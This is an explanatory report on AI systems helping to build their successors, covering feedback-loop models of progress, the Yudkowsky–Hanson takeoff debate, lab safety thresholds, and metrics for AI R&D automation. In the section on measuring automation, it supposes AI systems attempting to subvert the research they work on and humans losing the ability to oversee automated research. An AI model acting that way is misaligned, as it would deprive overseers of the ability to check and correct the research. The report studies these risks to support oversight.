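# AI systems that help build their successors: when the contribution becomes significant and how fast progress could then go

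## How AI systems help build their successors

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI. Developers already use their own systems for part of this work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents (programs that complete multi-step tasks with little supervision) write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still choose the priorities. The institute reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a process that needs no people, while other writers apply it to much weaker feedback. Under either definition, the practical question is how much AI help speeds up AI progress, and whether the faster progress then produces enough extra help to keep progress accelerating.

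### Good's argument

The best-known form of the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which roughly fits today's systems. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

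Good's argument supports only one step, from one machine to a better one. An intelligence explosion needs a long series of such steps, and Good assumed without argument that each improvement makes the next no harder. If the easiest improvements come first, the first machine might design a successor that is 10 percent better, which then designs one that is 5 percent better, followed by one that is 2.5 percent better, and so on. Every machine would be a better designer than the last, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent better than the first. A weaker assumption would have been enough for Good's conclusion, that difficulty rises no faster than the designers' skill, but it also needs evidence.

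Economists have much evidence on this from other fields, and most of it weighs against Good's argument. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point to industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort, because ideas become harder to find. They add that the argument could also fail if the process depends on something that cleverer machines do not supply, such as computing power.

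In another respect, Good's condition was stricter than necessary, because a machine can affect the pace of research before it beats people at everything. An AI system that only writes code well already gives researchers some help, and that help can grow gradually.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure tunes to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of development. Developers first collect and clean data, which takes much human labor. In pre-training, they expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples or reward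 it for good outputs, such as answers that people prefer, or mathematical solutions and code that pass a check. This takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of labor, some of which artificially generated data have begun to replace. Developers then connect the model to tools and other software, release it, and keep updating it as problems turn up.

Those stages turn a recipe into a product, but most AI research consists of improving the recipe. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to list what that involves. The paper is named after O\*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and it divides the work into more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

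A team might suspect that a different mix of training data would make its next model better at long programming jobs. Someone has to *decide* that the idea deserves people and chips ahead of rival ideas. The team then *designs* an experiment to test the idea, *builds* the dataset and code, and *runs* a series of small training jobs. It *analyzes* the results to see whether the gain is real and would hold in a model a hundred times larger. Finally, it *communicates* the findings to the people who choose the training recipe for the next large model, and they decide what to try next.

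Each phase involves a lot of unglamorous work. Epoch AI's "run" phase, for instance, includes monitoring training jobs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to users reliable. The list follows the phases of research rather than the stages of training because tasks such as writing experiment code recur at every training stage. It also reflects how people work now, which may change. AI systems might not need memos summarizing experiments if they can pass the results to one another in some other way.

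An idea has to get through every phase of research before it improves a model that anyone uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of AI use inside the company, describes research as a process in which a failure at any step can constrain the whole. A large speedup on one task can therefore mean a much smaller speedup for the project. Suppose that building takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64 percent of its former time, so it moves about 1.6 times as fast. Even if building took no time at all, the project would move only about 1.7 times as fast unless the other phases sped up too. For this reason, OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

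### People, data and computing power

The inputs to this work are people, data and computing power ("compute"). People write code, run experiments and supply research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve attention. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate in the same collection puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. Much less is known about data, and there are almost no public figures for what developers spend on it.

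AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces the released model. Experimental compute goes to testing ideas before that run. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they are answering customers or working as research agents inside the company.

Final training runs account for a small part of what AI developers spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. These figures cover only three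 companies, and they measure dollars rather than calculations performed. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does, so their share of the calculations is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

Developers also have to divide their chips between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, after roughly quadrupling its capacity in each of the two preceding years. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and serving users.

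When an AI agent takes over work from a researcher, inference compute replaces some human labor. Companies do not publish how much of their research budgets they spend this way, but the amount has been rising steeply. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. But an agent's ideas need testing just as a person's do. If a company doubled its number of researchers, human or artificial, without adding experimental compute, twice as many researchers would be waiting for the same chips. One of the main disputes is how far extra intelligence can make up for a shortage of experiments.

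In this argument, research produces algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. On the simplest assumption, doubling efficiency improves a model's capabilities as much as doubling training compute, so better software can partly substitute for more chips.

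### Three loops and their delays

AI can help build its successors through chips as well as software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, distinguish three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code that developers use to build the next AI, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Fully automating this loop would mean automating the work of the technical staff at a company such as OpenAI. The main delay is training a new model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. Post-training improvements can arrive sooner.

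In the chip-technology loop, AI systems improve the design of chips and the processes for making them, so that each chip does more. This research happens at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Improvements take many months to have an effect, because a factory has to adopt the new technology and then produce enough chips to matter. The delay varies a good deal. A factory can often start printing a new chip design at once, whereas an improvement to ASML's machines has to wait until the new machines are built and installed.

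In the chip-production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running more chip factories (fabs) and by doing the mining and transport that fabs depend on. Building a fab takes years. The loop also requires robots that can do a wide range of physical work, and how quickly those robots could multiply is a separate question.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then factory work. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own employees doing it. Chip research is also mostly mental work, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and the experiments happen in the physical world. Forethought puts factory work last because robotics has advanced slowly.

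The paper then distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how many loops each needs. A *software* explosion needs only the software loop. An *AI-technology* explosion needs both better software and better chips. A *full-stack* explosion needs all three loops, including the physical production of chips. The paper uses "explosion" for any feedback that makes AI progress very fast, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case where capabilities reach infinity in a finite time.

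Delays such as training time limit how suddenly progress could speed up. As long as a new model takes three months to train, a single line of models can go through at most four full generations a year, however able the researchers are. AI might find ways to shorten the delays. But even with short delays, the feedback loop can fade if each round yields less improvement than the one before, so the strength of the loop also has to be measured.

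### How strong the feedback must be

The measure is based on elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If adding one percent more researchers leads to half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

Feedback strength is an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent, summed over all the loops. The strength of a single loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The simplest model that Cunningham and colleagues use holds the amount of compute fixed and has two loops. In the first, existing discoveries affect the search for new ones directly, by providing tools and by leaving fewer easy ones to find. In the second, existing discoveries make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the search.

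In an invented example, a one percent gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent through the direct loop. The same gain also raises AI capabilities by 2 percent on some scale, and each percent of capability adds 0.2 percent to the rate of discovery. The loop through AI then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the two loops total 0.8. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the loop through AI would have a strength of 0.8 and the total would be 1.2.

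The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 matters because one is the threshold. The growth rate of efficiency is the rate of discovery divided by the efficiency already reached. When efficiency rises by one percent and discovery rises by more than one percent, the growth rate goes up. When discovery rises by less, it goes down. With efficiency written as *A*, the growth rate as *g* and feedback strength as *s*, and with *s* constant, *g* is proportional to *A* raised to the power *s* − 1. This gives three regimes:

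- Below one, growth slows as efficiency rises, and progress fizzles unless outside inputs keep growing.
- At exactly one, growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain every year.
- Above one, growth keeps speeding up even if no one adds people or chips. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

Each tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, at a strength of 1.2, and by 10^−0.2, or about 0.63, at a strength of 0.8. The table shows how long such gains take if efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year and no outside inputs are added.

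| Feedback strength | First tenfold gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years | 10.6 years |
| 1.0 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |

The three cases look much alike at first. The first tenfold gain takes 1.7 years in one case and 2.7 in another, which would be hard to distinguish with uncertain measurements, but by the fourth gain the gap is more than twentyfold. Taken literally, the bottom row reaches infinite efficiency after about four and a half years, which no real process can do, so the strength would have to fall before then. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until that part nears its ceiling or another part holds it back. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical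 capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Progress can still be fast when the strength of the feedback is below one. AI has advanced quickly for years while companies kept adding researchers and chips, and it could continue to do so. The threshold of one matters for what happens when those additions stop or can no longer keep up. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimated that current feedback was below one but rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a November assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

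There are four main views of where this leads. Some researchers think that better software alone can drive rapid acceleration on roughly the existing stock of chips. Others think that computing power and data will limit the software loop, because new ideas need experiments and new models need training data. A third group expects chips, factories and robots to complete the loop, which would make the acceleration slower to start but perhaps harder to exhaust. Others think that the existing chip supply chain, with its few specialized suppliers and long construction times, will determine the pace regardless of what happens in the laboratories. These views can overlap, and much of the disagreement is about quantities: how much AI contributes to research now, whether the feedback strength exceeds one, how fast robots could build more robots, and which loop closes first.

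## When a contribution counts as significant

People who agree about how much work AI does inside the leading laboratories still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, largely because they define the term differently. METR distinguishes three definitions. The loosest counts any feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models, and METR lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use it. The second requires feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, which means a feedback strength above one. The third requires full autonomy. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply the term to a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and they add, "We are not there yet".

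Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the loosest definition and has not yet begun under the strictest. Some writers use more than one definition. Clark, for example, quoted in Cunningham's (2026) collection *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' own productivity compounds.

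Neither autonomy nor acceleration implies the other. Autonomy depends on who does the work, and feedback strength on how much each gain helps with the next. In a laboratory with no people, AI could build every successor unaided, but with a feedback strength of only 0.7, progress would slow down unless someone kept adding chips. A laboratory whose human staff still choose every research direction could, in principle, have a feedback strength above one. The METR researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and asked instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

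The old picture of a program that rewrites itself also causes confusion. An online post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls this "hard" self-improvement, in which the AI produces a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals. In the "easy" kind, AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI. Nearly all of the current debate is about the easy kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement can come from agents, people, automated tests and computers working together. It also warns that more participation by AI does not by itself show a loop, since there is a loop only if the gains from one round increase the capacity for the next.

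### Five levels of control

A scheme from September 2026 grades AI systems by how much of the improvement process they control. The paper is called *The Last AI Built by Humans*, and its 35 Chinese authors include researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels as follows:

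- At level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- At level 2, it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
- At levels 3 and 4, it takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release.
- At level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

Of the 491 existing papers sorted into these levels, about three quarters were at levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 percent, or roughly 29, were at level 5. Even at level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases, so the 5.9 percent figure is not evidence that AI is already building its successors. Sustained gains over several generations of models remain an open problem.

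The part that improves can also be quite small. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of skills for robots and other embodied agents, places its own method on the first three levels, although the method changes only something outside the model. The scheme helps identify who decides what, but it doesn't measure speed, so a level 5 system could be improving quickly, slowly or hardly at all.

### The threshold dispute

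In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether self-improvement has a definite starting point.

Like Good, Yudkowsky reasoned that a better AI might design an even better one, so each improvement could help produce the next. He compared this with a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies away if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, but grows by itself if each causes slightly more than one. Similarly, programmers do most of the improving at first, but past some threshold the system does most of it, and the pace no longer depends on them.

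In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" (quoted in Cunningham), or how much better or faster thinking becomes when it is used to build minds. He thought these returns would produce steady, moderate growth only by coincidence, since progress would fizzle out if they were much smaller and explode if they were much larger. He also cited human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to a species that can build nuclear reactors.

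Hanson thought that this gave far too much weight to one system. He argued that intelligence consists of many parts, that most innovations are small, and that they spread through trade and copying. Firms and cities also use their own products to become more productive, yet they do not overtake the rest of the world within days. Hanson objected to the idea that a single project could produce very fast growth alone, but he thought such growth was possible. In a 2008 article that Cunningham also quotes, he suggested that the world economy's doubling time, then about 15 years, might fall to between a week and a month.

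The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a simpler argument in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). Before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Developers will use the mediocre AI as soon as it is worth its cost, so AI's contribution should grow gradually, and progress should speed up well before any system can do the research alone. He did not think human evolution was a good guide. Evolution did not select apes for the ability to do science, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product, whereas AI developers select for useful abilities from the start.

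Christiano also proposed a test, under which a path counts as "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The label is a little misleading, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than any rate the world economy has sustained.

The disagreement depends on whether an AI system that is half-competent at research can contribute much. Christiano's argument holds if research ability is a collection of separable skills, because a system with some of them would then already be useful. But if some crucial ingredient is missing until late, earlier systems contribute little and the last step is large.

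Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes the separable kind in detail in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. Researchers once had to derive by hand the gradients used to adjust a network's weights, and repeat the work for each family of models. Then software such as Theano automated the mathematics and opened the field to many more people. Better methods of choosing training settings often reduce the searching needed tenfold compared with trying every combination on a grid. Newer tools write the low-level code that runs on the chips. Each tool makes some of the work easier, many areas of research benefit, and the research improves the tools. Drexler adds that AI can also coordinate the tools, so no single tool has to be general.

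His account still allows for progress to speed up sharply near the end, because he expects only incremental change from relaxing one bottleneck but a revolution once all of them are broken.

The record to 2026 favors the views of Hanson, Christiano and Drexler on how the process would start. AI became useful to AI researchers long before it could replace them, and current systems look a lot like Christiano's mediocre self-improvers. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated before had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

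Other parts of the 2008 debate have held up less well. The compact program that Yudkowsky imagined improving its own design does not resemble systems that need hundreds of thousands of chips and large staffs. Hanson expected progress to come from slowly accumulating many separate pieces of knowledge and software, and did not foresee how far one general training method could go. Christiano's economic test remains undecided, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years.

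Yudkowsky's threshold is also untested, since no system has reached it. A gradual start is not evidence against it, because a nuclear pile also approaches its critical point gradually as physicists add uranium. Small, steady gains in AI's usefulness could likewise raise the feedback strength from 0.8 to 1.2. No single month would stand out, but progress would follow a quite different course once the strength passed 1. Christiano could then be right that AI's contribution grows gradually, and Yudkowsky could still be right that its effect changes at a threshold.

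### Five yardsticks

For judging a particular laboratory, people use at least five measures of AI's contribution.

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written | The fraction of new code that AI produces | The value of the code, and all work other than coding |
| Uplift | How much more a person produces with AI than without it | Delays that no individual controls, such as waiting for chips |
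| Progress multiplier | How many times faster research as a whole advances with AI help | Whether the speedup will grow, hold steady or fade |
| Automatability | How much of the research AI could do with no people | The value of AI that helps people without replacing them |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Whether progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs | Large speedups that stop short of this |

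These measures can give very different results for the same laboratory. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the labor in a research project and does it ten times faster than people would. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours of human work and 8 hours of AI work, or 28 hours in total, so the labor goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the 20 human hours would remain, so the labor could never go more than 5 times faster.

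Research also needs experiments, which run on chips, and the stock of chips has not changed. Suppose that labor has half the weight in research, so that one percent more labor gives half a percent more progress. Progress then rises with the square root of labor, so 3.6 times the labor gives about 1.9 times the progress. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to about 2.2 times. The square root is an assumption, and much of the argument about computing power is over whether it overstates or understates the gain from more labor.

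This laboratory could accurately report that AI does 80 percent of the work, that labor goes 3.6 times faster, or that progress is slightly less than twice as fast. AI's share of the code might be higher than 80 percent, since coding is among the easier tasks to hand over. By early 2026, AI generated half of the new code at Google, but one can conclude little about the pace of research without knowing which code AI wrote.

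The example also doesn't show whether the acceleration continues. A laboratory that reaches 1.9 times its old pace and stays there has sped up once. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the better models produced by the faster research would have to raise the multiplier again, by enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

The same laboratory might not have reached even the lowest milestone for automatability. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, has proposed three milestones, which Cunningham quotes. A field reaches *adequacy* when machines can barely produce its output without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up progress. If the AI in the example does 80 percent of the work but cannot do the rest, research would stop without people,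 so the laboratory has not reached adequacy.

The best measure depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting next year's models needs the progress multiplier. A government worried about losing track of the research would find automatability more useful, because it shows how little human involvement the research might soon need. The share of code written by AI is the easiest to count but probably the least informative.

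### What the companies treat as dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that names a level of AI research ability at which the company would need stronger precautions. All three refer to full automation in some form, and two also refer to speed.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets a threshold that a model can cross in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at both twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. Automated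 research must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must point to still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling the speed of algorithmic research if compute growth doesn't also speed up. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two normal years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. The laboratory in the 80 percent example could not do this, because its research can never go more than 2.2 times faster. With labor at half the weight, a threefold speedup requires labor to go nine times faster, so people could do at most a ninth of the work.

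Anthropic concedes in its policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2026 it clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean twice the productivity of researchers. In July it addressed a harder case, in which AI help makes research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, while ideas become so much harder to find that the underlying pace halves. The progress multiplier is then two, but the observed rate of progress has not changed. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two effects might go on offsetting each other. That makes sense in a test for runaway acceleration, but it means that a laboratory could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing this part of the threshold.

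OpenAI puts fully automated AI research at its highest risk level, Critical, according to The Rundown AI. One indicator is that improvements from one model generation to the next consistently take a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The fixed base year makes the indicator easier to apply than Anthropic's comparison with an imagined pace without AI. But having several times as many chips as in 2024 would bring a company partway to the threshold even without automation.

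Google DeepMind's threshold is reached when AI fully automates a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The company is concerned that stronger successors could emerge faster than effective defenses. Automating a single team is a lower bar than automating Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff, though Anthropic allows the AI to cost up to five times as much.

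Anthropic's recent findings are mostly about whether its models could replace researchers. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold. It also said that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, and it described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

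The card for its successor, Mythos 5.2, includes an outside opinion from METR (2026), which had access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR considered the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

The other half of the threshold now looks more pressing. In a later and better-informed assessment, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is close to the policy's doubling. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on the baseline, how much of the gain comes from automation, and whether the trend points to further acceleration. Not all outside readers have accepted the company's account. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) used a heading that begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for his discussion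 of the card's treatment of automated research.

### Measuring automation directly

Outsiders could judge such claims better if companies published more data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and argue that no single one tracks automation perfectly. Existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out skills such as choosing which ideas to pursue. These benchmarks also measure what AI can do in a test, which may differ from what it does for a company.

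One of their proposals is to give the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone, and to people and AI together. This would come close to measuring Cotra's milestones. If AI alone outperforms people alone, research on those tasks is near parity. If it also outperforms the mixed teams, human involvement is making the results worse. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers as subjects, and the results depend heavily on which tasks the organizers choose.

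Other metrics use a company's ordinary records. They include how researchers divide their time, how the company divides its compute, how many researchers it employs, and what share of its research spending goes to compute rather than people. Some of these are ambiguous. Chan and colleagues suggest that a falling headcount would indicate automation, but frontier developers were hiring fast while AI was taking over more of the coding. Compute's share of spending could rise because AI is replacing people or because the company is buying more chips for training.

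Most of the metrics concern oversight. Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since AI agents leave detailed logs and people might have more time to check them. It could also widen the gap if agents produce more work than people can review, or if researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes. To find out, companies could track how often AI-produced code and analyses have defects at each level of human review. They could also count attempts by AI systems to subvert the research, and list the actions that AI may take without human approval. A rise in defects would be much more worrying if AI also had a larger role in deciding which models to train and release.

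Chan and colleagues recommend that companies begin with the easiest metrics to collect, such as staff surveys and headcount, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive ones. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some similar figures, including measures of contributors' productivity. OpenAI also reports how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed values at which these figures would trigger limits on automation.

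## The view that better software alone can drive rapid acceleration

On this view, AI progress could speed up enormously without any new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI becomes able to do everything a remote worker at a leading AI company can do, and that the stock of chips stays fixed from that day. They don't expect chip production to stop, but the assumption isolates the effect of software. If software alone can keep progress accelerating, extra chips will only help.

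A software explosion could happen in existing data centers. This matters for policy because most proposals for governing AI are based on the amount of hardware a developer has or uses. Eth and Davidson warn that fast software progress would quickly make such measures outdated.

### Millions of researchers on the same chips

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years, because training compute grows faster than the compute needed to run each copy. A developer that doubles a model's size will usually double the training data too, which quadruples the training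 compute but only doubles the compute needed to run each copy.

Probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

Each copy may do less work than a person, though. Recent models do better when they think for longer, so the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second. In that case, even ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this stage to be short because running costs fall so quickly. They estimate that AI efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and under four months for the price of running a model. The second estimate is probably too short, since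 it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

One guess is that with so many extra researchers, efficiency would double every month or two instead of every six months. This large jump could happen only once, and progress might keep accelerating afterward or begin to slow.

### The return to research

Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show what determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers will need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers will need four and a half months. Progress slows in this case because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles.

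Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers instead of six. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, less time than the first doubling took, and if the work keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling is faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last and slows down if it takes more.

The return to research, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work ever done in the field) doubles. Software improvements include better capabilities as well as lower costs. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

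The effect on speed follows in three steps:

1. One doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
2. Research effort grows in step with software, so twice as much work gets done each month as during the previous doubling.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

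At *r* = 1 every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. At *r* = 0.8 each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, the next three take about 7, 8.5 and 10 months. At *r* = 1.2 each takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so after the same six-month start the next three take about 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. Feedback strength in this model equals 2 − 1/*r*, so it passes one exactly when *r* does.

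The argument depends heavily on the second step, which assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done on the same chips, although they have to share those chips for their experiments. The step also ignores duplicated effort. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that ten people working for one month achieve less than one person working for ten months, and that allowing for this would bring both the accelerating and the fading paths closer to a steady exponential. They think AI researchers would waste less effort than people do, since copies can share what they know.

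A constant *r* of 1.2, like any constant feedback strength above one, would take software to infinity in a finite time. The shrinking doubling times add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months. The first thirty doublings make software a billion times better and take about 53 months, so infinitely many more would have to fit into less than two months. By the sixty-first, software would be doubling in about four hours, which leaves no time to train or test anything. Some limit must stop this well before then, either because *r* falls or because some step cannot go any faster.

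### Estimating the return

Researchers can estimate *r* from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast cumulative research effort grew. If software doubled every 12 months while cumulative effort doubled every 18, *r* would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch AI and add their own rough figure for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
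|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn Atari games) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give image recognition the most weight, because it relies on the same kind of neural networks as today's leading models. Epoch AI measured effort in that field by the number of people publishing in it, and estimated *r* at between 0.8 and 2.4. An early look at language models suggested a value at least as high. The figure for algorithms in general is much weaker evidence. It divides a median improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

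Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments to *r*. Counting improvements made after training, such as tools and fine-tuning, alongside better training methods might raise it by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which the efficiency figures only partly capture, might raise it by another factor of two. These two adjustments give a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. The third lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing fast, and some of it must have depended on that growth.

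A high value would not be unusual. In earlier work, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had halved the cost of computing about seven times over the long run, and about five times for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. Those figures are probably too high, because they include gains that came from practice and larger factories rather than research.

The adjustments matter more than the measurements. The best-supported estimate of *r*, 1.4 for image recognition, would fall to 0.7 if a fixed stock of chips halved the return, and progress would fade. Getting it back above one would take at least some of the upward adjustments, which are guesses about things nobody has measured well. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson acknowledges that algorithmic progress might go only half as fast without growth in training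 compute, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that other estimates of *r* also fall on both sides of one and rest on poor data.

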